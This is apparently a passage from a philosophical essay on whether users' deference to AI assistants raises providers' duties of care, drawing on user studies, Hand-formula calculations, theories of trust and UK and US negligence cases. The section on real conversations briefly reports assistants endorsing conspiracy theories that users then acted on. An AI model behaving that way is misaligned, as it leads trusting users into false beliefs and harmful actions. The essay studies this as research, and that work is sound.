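In the skin study, the AI system made a single prediction about each photograph. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, let people have a conversation with the AI. They gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache at the cinema, and asked them to name possible conditions and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

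When Bean and colleagues gave the models the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using models. The groups were about equally good at deciding what to do.

If participants had simply adopted whatever the models told them, they should have done better. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, but many participants left it out of their final answer. They don't seem to have been exercising healthy skepticism either, because their choices were only slightly better than a random selection from the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, while participants listed an average of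 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct.

What people tell the assistant also matters. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the first message left out information needed for a correct answer. These users resemble C, who asked about ibuprofen without mentioning warfarin. In one case, two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

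Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the models were already old when the paper came out, and its accuracy figures are a poor guide to current assistants. The researchers expected newer models to score higher on medical tests, but were unsure whether people using them would do better too. The contrast with Shaw and Nave's results probably depends less on the model. Shaw and Nave's participants could give the chatbot the full question, and it gave one definite answer. When an assistant offers several possibilities, a user who wants to defer to it still has to choose between them.

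### What people say about trust and what they do

Surveys and ratings often suggest that people are wary of AI advice, especially on moral questions. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports Myers and Everett's (2025) finding that people expect AI advisers to be more utilitarian, meaning more concerned with the best overall outcome, and distrust advisers who reason that way. If people acted on this distrust, deference to AI's moral advice would be a small problem.

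*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies comparing trust with behavior. The studies tested whether participants revised their judgments about everyday moral dilemmas after receiving advice. In the first study, participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than AI ones, but the AI advisers were just as persuasive.

In the second study, participants interacted with a real language model. How far they moved toward its advice did not depend on its past performance or on how trustworthy they judged it to be. This suggests that users may not defer for the right reasons. On Zagzebski's account, a person may defer to a source after conscientiously judging that it is more likely than they are to reach the truth. Evidence about the model's past performance should matter a great deal to that judgment, but these participants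 seem not to have used it.

In the third study, the model gave good reasons for its recommendation, absurd reasons, or none. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, while absurd reasons may have made the advice less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people assess each response as it comes and accept it if it seems good enough. That is a low standard, but it would stop an assistant from persuading people of just anything. So when the assistant tells the daughter in the earlier example that moving her mother into a care home would not be wrong, she might read its reasons, find nothing absurd in them, and go ahead, even though the reasons did little to convince her.

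*Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes a study of 6,896 people in 12 countries. Participants generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, but they still tended to adjust their judgments toward the AI's advice, especially when it appealed to duties and rules rather than overall outcomes.

So low stated trust is not good evidence that people will check what an assistant tells them, though trust may still matter. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who reported more trust in AI followed more of its wrong answers, whereas judged trustworthiness made no difference in Landes and colleagues' second study. The tasks may explain the different results. A reasoning problem has a right answer, so it matters whether the chatbot is good at such problems. With a moral dilemma, people may consider whether the advice sounds acceptable, and it can even if they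 distrust the adviser. Because of when Shaw and Nave measured trust, it is also possible that relying on the AI led people to trust it more.

A shift in moral judgment is harder to interpret than a wrong answer to a puzzle. Someone who changes her mind after hearing advice may have noticed a consideration she had overlooked, which would be good. People also disagree about the right answer to many dilemmas, so the studies of moral advice can measure whether people changed their judgments but not whether the change harmed them.

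### Authority projection in real conversations

All of these participants knew they were in an experiment. Sharma and colleagues studied what users do when nobody has set them a task, using 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations. One of their scales measured authority projection, the habit of treating the AI as a superior. Anthropic gives approximate rates for each level in its summary of the results.

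| Level | How the user treats the assistant | Example | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | As a tool or a peer | Disagrees freely | Nearly all |
| Mild | Occasionally as an authority on some subject | "You're the expert on this" | 1 in 175 |
| Moderate | Regularly as having better judgment than the user | "You know better than me" | 1 in 8,500 |
| Severe | As a sovereign or divine authority | "I submit to your wisdom completely" | 1 in 3,900 |

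Severe authority projection is rare, but assistants have many users. Sharma and colleagues illustrate their other findings with a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. If its users behaved like Claude's users, a rate of one in 3,900 would mean severe authority projection in about 26,000 conversations a day.

These rates don't measure how many people defer, so deference can be common even though authority projection is rare. The scale picks out people who express an unusual attitude. B would have been in the top row, because asking a question and acting on the answer leaves no sign of submission in the conversation. A person could also write "you're the expert on this" and then check everything. Shaw and Nave's experiments, by contrast, recorded ordinary people accepting an ordinary answer.

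Sharma and colleagues also rated each conversation for "disempowerment potential", the risk that it will lead the user to false beliefs, to value judgments that are not really their own, or to actions that go against their values. A typical example of the last is a user who asks what to say to a partner and sends the assistant's reply word for word. The rate was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% for health, and below 1% for software development. Disempowerment potential tended to be higher in conversations with more severe authority projection.

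They then looked for signs of actual harm. Some users had acted on a conspiracy theory that the assistant had endorsed, for instance by confronting people or ending relationships. Others regretted sending a message the assistant had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Signs of harmful false beliefs appeared in about one conversation in 2,100, and signs of regretted or misaligned actions in about one in 5,600. Among conversations with at least moderate disempowerment potential, these signs were more common where authority projection was more severe. They were more strongly associated with authority projection and emotional attachment than with vulnerability or dependence.

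This is the closest the evidence comes to showing that deference leads to harm outside the laboratory, but something else could have caused both the authority projection and the harm. A person who is becoming delusional might start to treat the assistant as divine and to confront imagined enemies, and would perhaps have done both even with a less obliging assistant. Long conversations could produce a similar pattern, because they give a user more opportunities to express submission and to report a bad outcome.

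The definitions also overlap. One example of severe distortion of value judgments is a user who writes "I only trust your ethical guidance", which could equally be an example of authority projection. When a single remark counts toward both ratings, the ratings will be associated to some degree.

Role-play is another possible explanation. In some of the conversations with severe authority projection, users called the assistant "Master" and themselves its servant or dog, and Sharma and colleagues note that the settings included creative role-play and pet-play. Someone who submits to a character in a story has not necessarily handed over any real decisions. The researchers also found that in many of the flagged conversations the user demanded that the AI call them "Master", so these conversations should not have been flagged. Such errors might help explain why the severe level was more common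 than the moderate one, which is unexpected on a scale of increasing severity.

An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings in a test set were within one level of a human's. That is reassuring about the broad pattern, but on a four-level scale a rating can be within one level and still confuse moderate with severe. Small error rates also matter because severe cases are rare. If the model wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 10,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up nearly 40% of the conversations it rated severe.

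Some of the study's limitations would lead it to underestimate harm. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations one at a time, so they could detect harm only if the user mentioned it before the conversation ended. Someone who went to hospital after taking ibuprofen might never return to tell the assistant.

### Users approve of the risky conversations

Sharma and colleagues analyzed more than 500,000 Claude.ai conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average, whether the risk was to users' beliefs, values or actions.

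Approval was below average when there were signs that a user had already taken an action or made a judgment that was not really their own. This is partly because the researchers often identified those cases by expressions of regret. But users who don't know that an answer was wrong have no reason to complain about it, and those who showed signs of having adopted false beliefs continued to give above-average ratings.

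The people who leave ratings may be unlike other users, and each rating covers a whole conversation, so we can't tell which part the user liked. We also don't know how the same people would have rated a more careful response. They may have liked a well-written message without considering whose judgment it expressed. The finding also concerns disempowerment potential, not authority projection, so it doesn't establish that deferential users are easier to please.

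Even so, a provider should not treat approval as evidence that it is serving deferential users well. It would be worse if training on approval made assistants more inclined to make decisions for people. Sharma and colleagues tested one version of this possibility with a preference model, which scores possible responses during training. They had Claude Opus 4.5 generate 3,600 test conversations, kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering answers, and selected the responses to these that the preference model scored highest. This did not substantially increase or reduce the share of disempowering answers, so the preference model did little to prevent them.

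### Do people defer, and does deference make errors costlier?

Whether people defer to AI and whether deferring harms them are separate questions, and a study can answer one without the other. Landes and colleagues have good evidence that people accept moral advice from AI systems, but none that it left anyone worse off. The experiments with puzzles and skin images give the strongest evidence of deference, because when the AI was wrong, participants did worse than they did without it. We should be less sure how far this extends to decisions about one's own health or money. Incentives made Shaw and Nave's participants more careful. A real risk of bleeding might do the same, but people might check only the answers that already look dangerous, and B saw nothing to worry about.

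For a single answer, the claim that deference makes errors more harmful is almost true by definition, because someone who would have been right but adopts a wrong answer is worse off for having deferred. It is harder to show that people who defer more suffer more harm because of it, since researchers would have to change how much people defer and keep everything else the same. Shaw and Nave varied whether people had a chatbot and whether it was right, but the participants who followed it most closely may also have been worse at the problems. Xu and colleagues came closer by varying the order of the answers, and final accuracy did not change. Sharma and colleagues studied real conversations without varying anything.

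People who defer to an AI can be harmed by its errors and still benefit overall if it is usually right. The deferential laypeople in the skin study started almost seven points behind the others in accuracy and finished level with them, because the system they followed was usually right. If it had been right only half the time, the same reactions to written explanations would have lowered people's accuracy by about four points. The evidence therefore gives the provider of an accurate assistant more reason to find and fix the remaining errors than to persuade users to stop deferring.

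## Why being deferred to might create or raise a duty

Deference can make an assistant's errors more harmful, but that implies a duty only when combined with a moral premise. The two main candidates are that people should take precautions in proportion to the harm they can foresee, and that someone who has another person's trust has a responsibility not to let them down. These premises support different duties, and a critic can reject either one and still accept the other.

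### Foreseeable harm

The argument from foreseeable harm has four premises:

1. A provider ought to take a precaution when it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.
2. The expected harm from an answer is the chance that the answer is wrong, times the chance that the user acts on it if it is wrong, times the size of the loss.
3. Users who defer are more likely to act on a wrong answer.
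4. Providers can foresee this.

It follows that a provider ought to take some precautions for users who defer that it could reasonably skip if everyone checked.

The opening premise is the test Posner favors, which goes back to the American judge Learned Hand. Hand (1947) used a version of it in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a dispute over a barge that sank after careless towing set it adrift.

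A user who defers more can lose more from the same errors. In an invented example, an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, and acting on a wrong answer costs $10,000. User A acts on 20% of the wrong answers, and user B, who defers more, acts on 80%. The expected loss per question is 0.05 × 0.2 × $10,000 = $100 for A and 0.05 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $400 for B. Halving the errors would save A $50 and B $200 per question, so a precaution that did this for $120 a question would be worth taking for B but not for A.

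If the provider has to treat everyone alike, the result depends on how we weigh costs against savings. Suppose one user in ten is like B and the rest are like A. Halving the errors then saves an average of $65 a question, so on the usual reading of Hand's test an $80 precaution isn't worth taking. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, a law review article, argues for comparing people in pairs, starting with whoever bears the largest burden and whoever faces the largest expected loss. If the provider passed the cost on to its users, we would compare the $80 each user pays with the $200 B would save, and the test would require the precaution. The article defends this approach as fairer than adding everything up, though user A might object to paying $80 to save $50.

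The argument applies to anyone who acts on errors, and deference is only one reason people do that. By this argument, someone who doubts an answer but acts on it because they cannot afford a doctor has the same claim to extra care as B.

### What refusing to answer would cost

The calculation so far includes only the harm that answers do. Suppose that acting on a right answer is worth $1,000, and A acts on 50% of the right answers and B on 95%. B's habits are close to those of the people who consulted the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. The table shows what each user can expect from one question.

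| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from right answers | $475 | $902.50 |
| Loss from wrong answers | $100 | $400 |
| Net value of an answer | $375 | $502.50 |

Withholding the answer would therefore harm B more than A. A provider that refused medical questions to protect deferential users would harm those users most.

Making B more skeptical wouldn't necessarily help either. If a warning led B to behave exactly like A, the value of an answer to B would fall from $502.50 to $375, because A rejects half of the right answers along with most of the wrong ones.

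These results depend on the error rate. At an error rate of *e*, an answer is worth 500 − 2,500*e* dollars to A and 950 − 8,950*e* dollars to B. Deferring like B is better than checking like A as long as the error rate is below about 7%. Above about 10.6%, B would be better off with no answer, but A would still benefit until the rate reached 20%. Between 10.6% and 20%, deference does give the provider a reason to refuse, because answers that help people who check would harm those who don't.

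The stakes matter too. If acting on a wrong answer cost $20,000, an answer would be worth $275 to A and $102.50 to B, so A would lose more from a refusal. The calculation also assumes that a user who gets no answer gains and loses nothing. If B would have asked a pharmacist instead, refusing B would do less harm and might help.

In this example, cutting the error rate by one percentage point is worth $89.50 to B and $25 to A, whatever the starting error rate, counting both the losses avoided and the extra right answers. So deference consistently raises the value of accuracy, but it makes refusal the better choice only when errors are common or severe.

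### Trust and dependence

In the argument from harm, it makes no difference how B came to defer. Suppose one provider has spent months winning B's confidence, while B found another's assistant by accident. If B is equally likely to act on their errors, they owe B the same precautions. Many people would think that the provider who won B's confidence owes more. An argument from trust can explain why:

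1. Someone who has encouraged or accepted another person's dependence ought to protect the interests that depend on them.
2. A user who defers makes some of their interests depend on the assistant and its provider.
3. The provider has encouraged or accepted this dependence.

So the provider ought to protect those interests, and the more a user has entrusted to it, the more it has to protect.

Under Robert Goodin's principle of protecting the vulnerable, a person can have a duty to someone who depends on them without having encouraged or accepted that dependence. In *Protecting the Vulnerable*, Goodin argues that our special obligations extend well beyond the people to whom we have made promises or other commitments. According to the blog post *The Vulnerability Principle*, he traces all moral responsibilities to this principle. Because the principle ties the size of a responsibility to the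 degree of dependence, it is the most direct argument for a duty that grows with deference.

Another post, *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism*, explains that the main rival to Goodin's view is that people have special responsibilities only if they take them on voluntarily. Goodin thinks this view gives a poor account of professionals. According to *Professional Responsibilities*, he believes that the vulnerability of clients to the decisions of their doctors and lawyers shapes those professionals' duties, and that the contract alone doesn't explain them. *The Stranger Ethic* adds the example of the Good Samaritan, who helped an injured man without any prior agreement.

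Other philosophers think that trust involves more than dependence. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which began much of the modern discussion, Baier says that trusting people means relying on their good will. Kant's neighbors told the time by his regular habits. If he had overslept, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were relying on his routine and not on his concern for them. On her account, we trust someone when we leave something we value where they could harm it, confident that they won't.

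Trust also involves a belief in the other person's competence, as Baier says in *Trust*, her later Tanner Lectures. Hawley (2015), in *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence*, points out that a "terribly nice" person who overestimates how much he knows is untrustworthy too, though he deceives nobody on purpose. An assistant could be untrustworthy in the same way even if its provider had no bad intentions.

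Baier also gives a reason to limit the duty. A babysitter who decides to improve the nursery by painting it purple acts in an untrustworthy way, even if she means well, because the parents entrusted her with the child and not the decorating. Similarly, a user who asks whether two drugs are safe together has entrusted the assistant with that question. If the user's trust increases the assistant's duty, the assistant should get the answer right and mention anything that bears on it, but the duty doesn't extend to managing the user's diet, which the user hasn't asked it to do.

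### Expectations and assurances

T. M. Scanlon's theory of promising explains more precisely how one person can become answerable to another. *Limited Assurance* (Lewinsohn, 2021) quotes the six conditions of its central principle, Principle F. Put simply, the principle applies when you intentionally lead someone to expect that you will do something, you know they want to be assured of it, you aim to give them that assurance, and all of this is out in the open between you. You must then do it unless you have a special justification or they release you.

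The principle covers the expectations people create about their own conduct, so it doesn't apply to the statement that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. It might apply to a provider that assured users it checked every medical answer against a current drug database. If it does, the provider would have to do the checking, and B would have a complaint if it didn't, even if the answer happened to be right.

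*Criticism of Hume on Promises* (Pomona College, 2023) describes Scanlon's example of a man with a guilty secret who asks someone to promise not to tell it. The man would have acted no differently without the promise, yet it still binds the person who made it, because he wanted the assurance. If assurance is what matters, a user who double-checks everything has as strong a claim as one who never does. Scanlon's Principle F might therefore create a duty to users, but not a stronger one to those who defer more.

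Some of Scanlon's other principles fit deference better. Principle D requires due care not to give people false expectations about what you will do when they stand to lose significantly by relying on them. Principle L requires reasonable steps to prevent such a loss if you have already led them to rely on you. Both depend on how much someone has at stake, and according to Pomona College, a warning or compensation can satisfy them, while Principle F requires you to do what you led the person to expect. Principle M, quoted in Lee (2010), *Scanlon's Principle M*, forbids getting someone to do something by leading them to expect a return you don't intend to provide, when they will foreseeably lose by it. A provider would violate it if it persuaded people to hand over their medical histories for "personalized" answers, didn't intend to use the histories, and could foresee that patients like C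 would come to harm.

Lewinsohn thinks that Principle F imposes obligations too easily. In his example, a high school senior named Jacob wants to stop his father worrying that he will enlist. Jacob tells him that he doesn't want to enlist because he objects to how his country is fighting the war, has shin splints, and plans to go to college with the love of his life. Later the relationship ends, a friend dies in battle, and Jacob decides to enlist. He openly set out to assure his father but never gave his word, and Lewinsohn argues that he doesn't owe it to his father to stay home. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes rival theories on which a promise binds because the promisor exercises a power to create obligations, whatever the other person comes to expect. If these theories are right, a provider doesn't guarantee anything just by explaining why its assistant is likely to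 be accurate.

The difference between giving reasons and giving one's word is also central to assurance accounts of testimony. In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman (2005) argues that a speaker who tells you something invites you to trust her and takes on part of the responsibility for your belief. If she merely asserts it in your presence, you have to judge for yourself how reliable she is. In his example, Stephen thinks Anna was cruel to her mother but wants to avoid a row, so he muses aloud, as if to himself, that some of her remarks seemed a bit cruel. Anna may come to believe it, but she can't demand that he justify it, as she could if he had told her so. Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* similarly describes a speaker as explicitly assuming responsibility for the truth of what he says.

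An assistant that answers "yes, that's safe" seems to be telling the user something, not just thinking aloud. On Hinchman's account, it would be inviting both A and B to trust it, but only B accepted. This suggests that deference affects who has a complaint afterward more than what the speaker ought to have done beforehand, since a speaker who invites trust should be ready for someone to accept.

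The philosopher Sanford Goldberg objects that such accounts confuse being entitled to hold someone responsible with having good reason to believe that the person is responsible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, he uses the case of a teenager who says he will be home by midnight. His parents may hold him responsible if he isn't, but it doesn't follow that they have good reason to believe he is a responsible person. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that an assurance is itself a reason for belief. But the objection does not challenge the listener's entitlement to hold the speaker responsible, which is what matters for a duty of care.

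Disclaimers affect the two arguments differently. Hinchman thinks that a speaker who adds "don't take my word for it" and points to a reference book is still making the claim, but has withdrawn the invitation to trust. If an assistant did this clearly, B would have less reason to feel let down. But for the argument from harm, a disclaimer matters only if it changes what people do. If B takes the ibuprofen anyway, the expected loss is the same.

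### Trust that nobody asked for

The most serious difficulty for the argument from trust is that people can trust someone who never wanted their trust. In Hawley's example, if I trust my colleague to remind me when a meeting is and feel cross when she doesn't, the mistake is mine. She had no obligation to remind me, and doing so would have been a kindness.

Hawley explains such cases by saying that trust, unlike mere reliance, is appropriate only where there is a commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her example of a man who always brings too much lunch to work because he misjudges quantities, so a colleague gets into the habit of eating his leftovers. He owes the colleague nothing on the day he gets the quantities right. But if the two regularly eat together and he has told her what he plans to bring tomorrow, she has some reason to expect an apology when he brings nothing.

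If dependence is enough to create a special responsibility, as Goodin argues, people can impose one on a stranger simply by deciding to depend on her. Suppose a man with diabetes bases his insulin dose on what a food blogger says she ate for breakfast. It seems unfair to make her write her posts with him in mind. The Good Samaritan had not agreed to help anyone either, but his case is different because the injured man had not chosen to depend on him.

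Goodin can reply that if the blogger knows about the man, she should at least tell him to stop. That seems right, but her duty is much smaller than a doctor's, even though the man's life depends on her posts as much as it might depend on a doctor's advice. So the extent of someone's dependence cannot alone determine how much we owe them.

Philosophers have debated a similar question about famous athletes, whom many people imitate without being invited to. Yorke and Archer's *Ambassadors of the Game* sets out the usual argument for holding celebrities to a higher standard. Celebrities have special influence over people's behavior, and anyone with such influence has special obligations as a role model, so celebrities have these obligations. Replacing "celebrities" with "AI assistants" gives something close to the argument from trust without its third premise.

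Randolph Feezell objects that celebrities are bad choices of role model. A defender can answer that being treated as role models may be enough to create the obligation. But Feezell thinks this would commit celebrities to a kind of dishonesty, because they would have to play a part they knew they were unsuited for. An assistant would have the same problem if it responded to unmerited deference by sounding more like a doctor. It would avoid this by telling users what it is bad at.

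Others object that role-model obligations require consent, which few celebrities have given. Yorke and Archer point out that elite players chose their careers knowing that people might imitate them. Earl Spurgin argues that public figures can acquire such obligations involuntarily, but only in their own field. On his view, a baseball star would have to set an example to young players in how he plays, but not in his marriage.

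Several difficulties in the case of athletes don't arise for AI assistants. Much of the debate about athletes concerns their private conduct, but users act on an assistant's answers, which are the product itself, and a company gives up no privacy by making them accurate. An athlete also can't speak to every admirer, while an assistant is already in conversation with each person who defers to it. Spurgin's limit is difficult to apply to a general-purpose assistant, which has no obvious field of its own. But a company that sells an assistant only as a coding tool has a better case for denying responsibility when users defer to the assistant on medical questions.

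### Four ways of having someone's trust

The terms "unsolicited" and "solicited" combine four situations that are useful to separate. Suppose a retired pharmacist's neighbors act on what she says about medicines.

Suppose she has put up a notice offering advice. By doing so she has invited their trust, and she ought to know what the notice implies she knows, including anything that has changed since she retired. Smith (2010), answering a question about role models on a philosophy website, makes a similar point about the golfer Tiger Woods. He thinks Woods took on some responsibility by letting others turn his celebrity into a marketable persona for endorsements. But Smith doesn't think we have a right to expect prominent people to be role models if they don't present themselves that way.

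Now suppose there is no notice, but a neighbor tells the pharmacist "I'll take whatever you suggest" and she suggests something. She didn't seek his trust, but she has knowingly accepted it. Baier thinks it plausible that trust is proper only if the trusted person has had some opportunity to accept or reject it, or to warn the other person if it is unacceptable. The pharmacist had that opportunity, since she could have told him to ask his doctor. Because she answered instead, she can't say afterward that his trust had nothing to do with her.

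In another version, the pharmacist earns a commission on the remedies her neighbors buy after talking to her. A contributor to AskPhilosophers argues that public figures who knowingly sought exposure and profited from it may owe the public something as a matter of fairness, though the argument doesn't settle what they owe. Profit makes it harder for the pharmacist to complain that precautions are a burden, since the money she earns from her neighbors' trust helps pay for them. On its own, though, profit seems a weak basis for a duty, because a novelist also earns royalties from a reader who mistakes her plots for medical advice, and she may never find out about the mistake.

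Finally, the pharmacist might merely notice that a neighbor copies whatever he sees her taking. She hasn't invited this or gained from it. If she sees him buying something that would hurt him, she should warn him, because doing so would take almost no effort. But she needn't study his prescriptions or keep her knowledge up to date for his sake.

The provider of a popular assistant has usually done more than notice that users defer to the assistant. It typically earns money from their use of it, or hopes to, and it can learn that many of them act on medical answers without checking. If the assistant keeps giving those answers, the provider is like a pharmacist who is told "I'll take whatever you suggest" and then recommends a medicine. Whether the provider has also invited users' trust depends on its marketing and on how the assistant presents itself.

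A provider might say that it refused users' trust by telling them the assistant makes mistakes. The strength of that defense depends on what else the provider does. If the pharmacist says "don't rely on me" and then confidently names a dose, she has both refused the neighbor's trust and invited it, and he will probably remember the dose better than the warning.

She could avoid the problem by never giving advice, but Hawley regards this as a vice in its own right. Hawley describes people who always hedge, avoid commitments and never volunteer information in case it is wrong. They avoid blame, but they are not much use to anyone. In the example with invented figures, an assistant that behaved this way would cost B $502.50 a question.

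### Does extra care reward carelessness?

User A took the trouble to ask a pharmacist. If a provider spends more to protect people who don't, A may end up paying part of the cost, and B may have even less reason to check next time. *Remoralising vulnerability* (2013) describes a related worry in British welfare debates. People whom policymakers class as vulnerable seem to escape blame for their circumstances, and the article cites a comparison of the concept to a "get out of jail free card".

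Protecting people is different from excusing them, however, as the case behind Hand's test illustrates. According to H2O's *United States et al. v. Carroll Towing Co., Inc., et al*, an entry in an online legal casebook, the defendant argued that the barge's owner had been negligent too, because the only man in charge of the barge had gone ashore. Hand applied his formula, found the owner partly at fault and reduced what it could recover, but the tug's side was still liable for its own carelessness. Similarly, we could think both that B should have checked the answer and that the provider should have made it more reliable.

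Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, use game theory to ask whether Hand's ruling would have led both sides to take efficient precautions. The same question arises with an assistant, because better answers reduce B's incentive to check them. If the error rate in the earlier example fell from 5% to 2.5%, an answer would be worth $726.25 to someone who defers like B and $437.50 to someone who checks like A. The advantage of deferring would rise from $127.50 to $288.75.

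Suppose A responds by deferring as much as B. A's expected loss from errors then rises from $100 to $200, although the assistant makes half as many errors. But A also benefits from many more right answers, and the net value to A of an answer rises from $375 to $726.25. A has adjusted sensibly to a better source, so it would be odd to call this carelessness. It would be a mistake, though, for A to notice that the assistant had improved at questions about drugs and begin to defer to it about chest pains as well.

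The objection is strongest when checking is easy and the user knows it. If the assistant had told B to read one line of the warfarin leaflet before taking anything, and B didn't bother, B would have little to complain about. The objection is weakest for people who have nobody else to ask. They aren't choosing to be careless, and they lose most if the assistant refuses to answer.

### Can an assistant owe anything?

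Someone could accept everything said about the pharmacist and deny that it applies to software. In Hawley's example, a shelf gives way and drops a vase. The owner may be disappointed in the shelf, but it would be silly to feel betrayed by it. Karen Jones, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that we can trust only things with wills, and can merely rely on machinery. If an assistant is machinery, it can't wrong B, even when it fails B.

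This does not affect the argument from harm. The owner of the vase can complain to the company that made the shelf, because the company should have expected people to put things on it.

The argument from trust requires someone who can accept trust. Jones interprets "having a will" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies, and she says that trusted agents can be "natural or artificial", so a provider qualifies and an assistant might. Hawley was skeptical about trusting groups because she doubted that the distinction between trust and reliance applies to them. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, concedes that Hawley's arguments shift the burden of proof to people who believe in group trust, but defends the idea with an account based on commitments. This approach seems natural for AI providers, since companies regularly make public commitments and customers complain when a company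 breaks them.

But B may never have thought about the provider, and may not even know which company it is. B might still trust the provider, since on Baier's account people can trust without being aware that they do. A patient who follows a leaflet in a hospital waiting room may not wonder who wrote it, but the hospital is still answerable for putting it there. Hinchman's account is harder to extend to such cases. On his view, telling someone something requires an intention that the listener recognizes, and the only intention B might recognize is the assistant's, if it has any. The provider's responsibility to B would then have to rest on the harm it could foresee and the expectations it had created, rather than on the idea that it gives its word whenever the assistant answers a question.

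## How the duties of professionals and mentors respond to reliance

Courts and professional bodies have long had to decide how people's reliance on doctors, bankers, priests and teachers affects the duties owed to them. Reliance sometimes creates a duty, raises the standard of care or changes what the duty requires. In a few cases, too much reliance defeats a claim. Most of the leading cases here are British.

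### A worker with one good eye

Edward Paris worked in a London council's garage and was almost blind in his left eye after a wartime injury. In May 1947 he struck a bolt with a steel hammer, and a splinter of metal flew into his right eye and blinded him. The council had learned of his condition from a medical examination the year before. It did not give goggles to anyone doing this kind of work.

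In *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1950), a majority of the House of Lords found the council negligent. According to E-Law Resources' *Paris v Stepney*, they did so because an injury would harm Paris, who had only one good eye, more seriously than a worker with two. The council owed a duty of care to everyone in the garage, and Paris's disability raised the standard of care it owed him.

The Court of Appeal had earlier ruled against Paris because it thought an employer should consider whether a worker is more likely to be injured, but not whether the injury would be more serious. Even Lord Simonds, who would have ruled for the council, rejected that distinction. Deference makes harm more likely, which the Court of Appeal would also have counted, so in that respect user B's claim to extra care is easier to accept than Paris's. But the council knew about Paris's eye, and nobody had told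 the assistant that B wouldn't check, which makes B's claim harder to accept.

Lord Simonds dissented because he thought the risk was too small. A witness with 37 years' experience had never seen a mechanic wear goggles for such repairs. A provider might similarly point out that its rivals don't take some precaution. The majority's decision suggests that the usual precautions for ordinary workers, or ordinary users, may not be enough for someone with a known vulnerability.

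*Withers v Perry Chain Co* (1961), a later case that cited *Paris v Stepney Borough Council*, suggests a limit to the employer's duty. An employee with dermatitis went back to work when both sides knew there was a small risk that it would return, and the Court of Appeal found for the employer. An employer doesn't have to stop adults from running a small risk they understand and accept. This limit wouldn't count against B, who didn't know about the risk of bleeding.

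### Advice that someone should have checked

Paris's case was about a known vulnerability, not reliance on advice. The main British case on reliance on advice is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964). An advertising agency wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills, and the client's bank supplied a favorable reference. The agency relied on it and lost £17,000. It could not recover the money because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". But the House of Lords held that without this disclaimer, the bank would have owed the agency a duty of care, even though they had no contract.

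Here reliance helps to create the duty. Before *Hedley Byrne*, people who lost money through a careless statement usually had no claim in negligence. In *Banca Nazionale del Lavoro SPA v Playboy Club London Limited and others* (2018), the UK Supreme Court explains that the duty in *Hedley Byrne* arose because an agency reasonably relied on a bank's statement and the bank knew it would.

Later judges limited the principle. In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), Caparo had taken over an electrical manufacturer, Fidelity, and said it had relied on Fidelity's audited accounts. The accounts showed a profit of about £1.3 million, but Caparo alleged that Fidelity had really lost more than £400,000. Caparo's lawyers argued that the auditors could be virtually certain a hostile bidder would rely on the published accounts, because such a bidder sees nothing else. This is an argument from deference,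 in which having no chance to check strengthens a person's claim.

The House of Lords rejected the idea that auditors owe a duty to anyone who might foreseeably rely on their work. Lord Bridge thought such a duty would let strangers use an expert's knowledge for whatever purpose they chose. For a duty to arise, the adviser has to know who is likely to rely on the advice, at least as a member of an identifiable group, and for what kind of transaction.

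The law can be strict about whose reliance counts. The Playboy Club wanted a bank reference for a gambler and, to keep its customers' gambling private, asked for it through an associated company. An Italian bank vouched for him up to £1.6 million, although he had no account there. He paid for his chips with two bad checks, and the club lost £802,940. The UK Supreme Court held that the bank owed the club nothing because it didn't know about the club.

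Reliance on the advice must also be reasonable. In *Steel and another v NRAM Limited* (2018), a solicitor acting for a borrower wrongly told the lender by email that the borrower was about to repay its whole loan. The lender gave up its security over the borrower's remaining property without checking its own file, which would have revealed the mistake, and lost almost £370,000. Rushton explains in *Steel v NRAM* that the trial judge found it neither reasonable nor foreseeable for the lender to rely on the email without checking. The Supreme Court restored his decision, so the solicitor had owed the lender no duty of care.

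In these cases, a person's failure to check advice supports their claim if the adviser should have expected it, but defeats the claim if the person ought to have checked. In *Caparo*, Lord Oliver's typical conditions for a duty included the adviser knowing that the other person would probably act on the advice without making independent inquiries.

American courts have a similar rule. In *Shayne Lynn v. Slang Worldwide, Inc. et al* (2025), the Vermont Supreme Court applied a widely used definition of negligent misrepresentation, under which a business that carelessly supplies false information is liable to people who justifiably rely on it. Shayne Lynn had merged his cannabis company with another firm after that firm's managers told him it was financially sound. The court dismissed his claim, partly because he alleged no facts showing that he was unable to discover the truth. Under the American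 rule, a claim based on unreasonable reliance fails because justifiable reliance is one of its elements, whereas in Britain unreasonable reliance tends to prevent a duty from arising.

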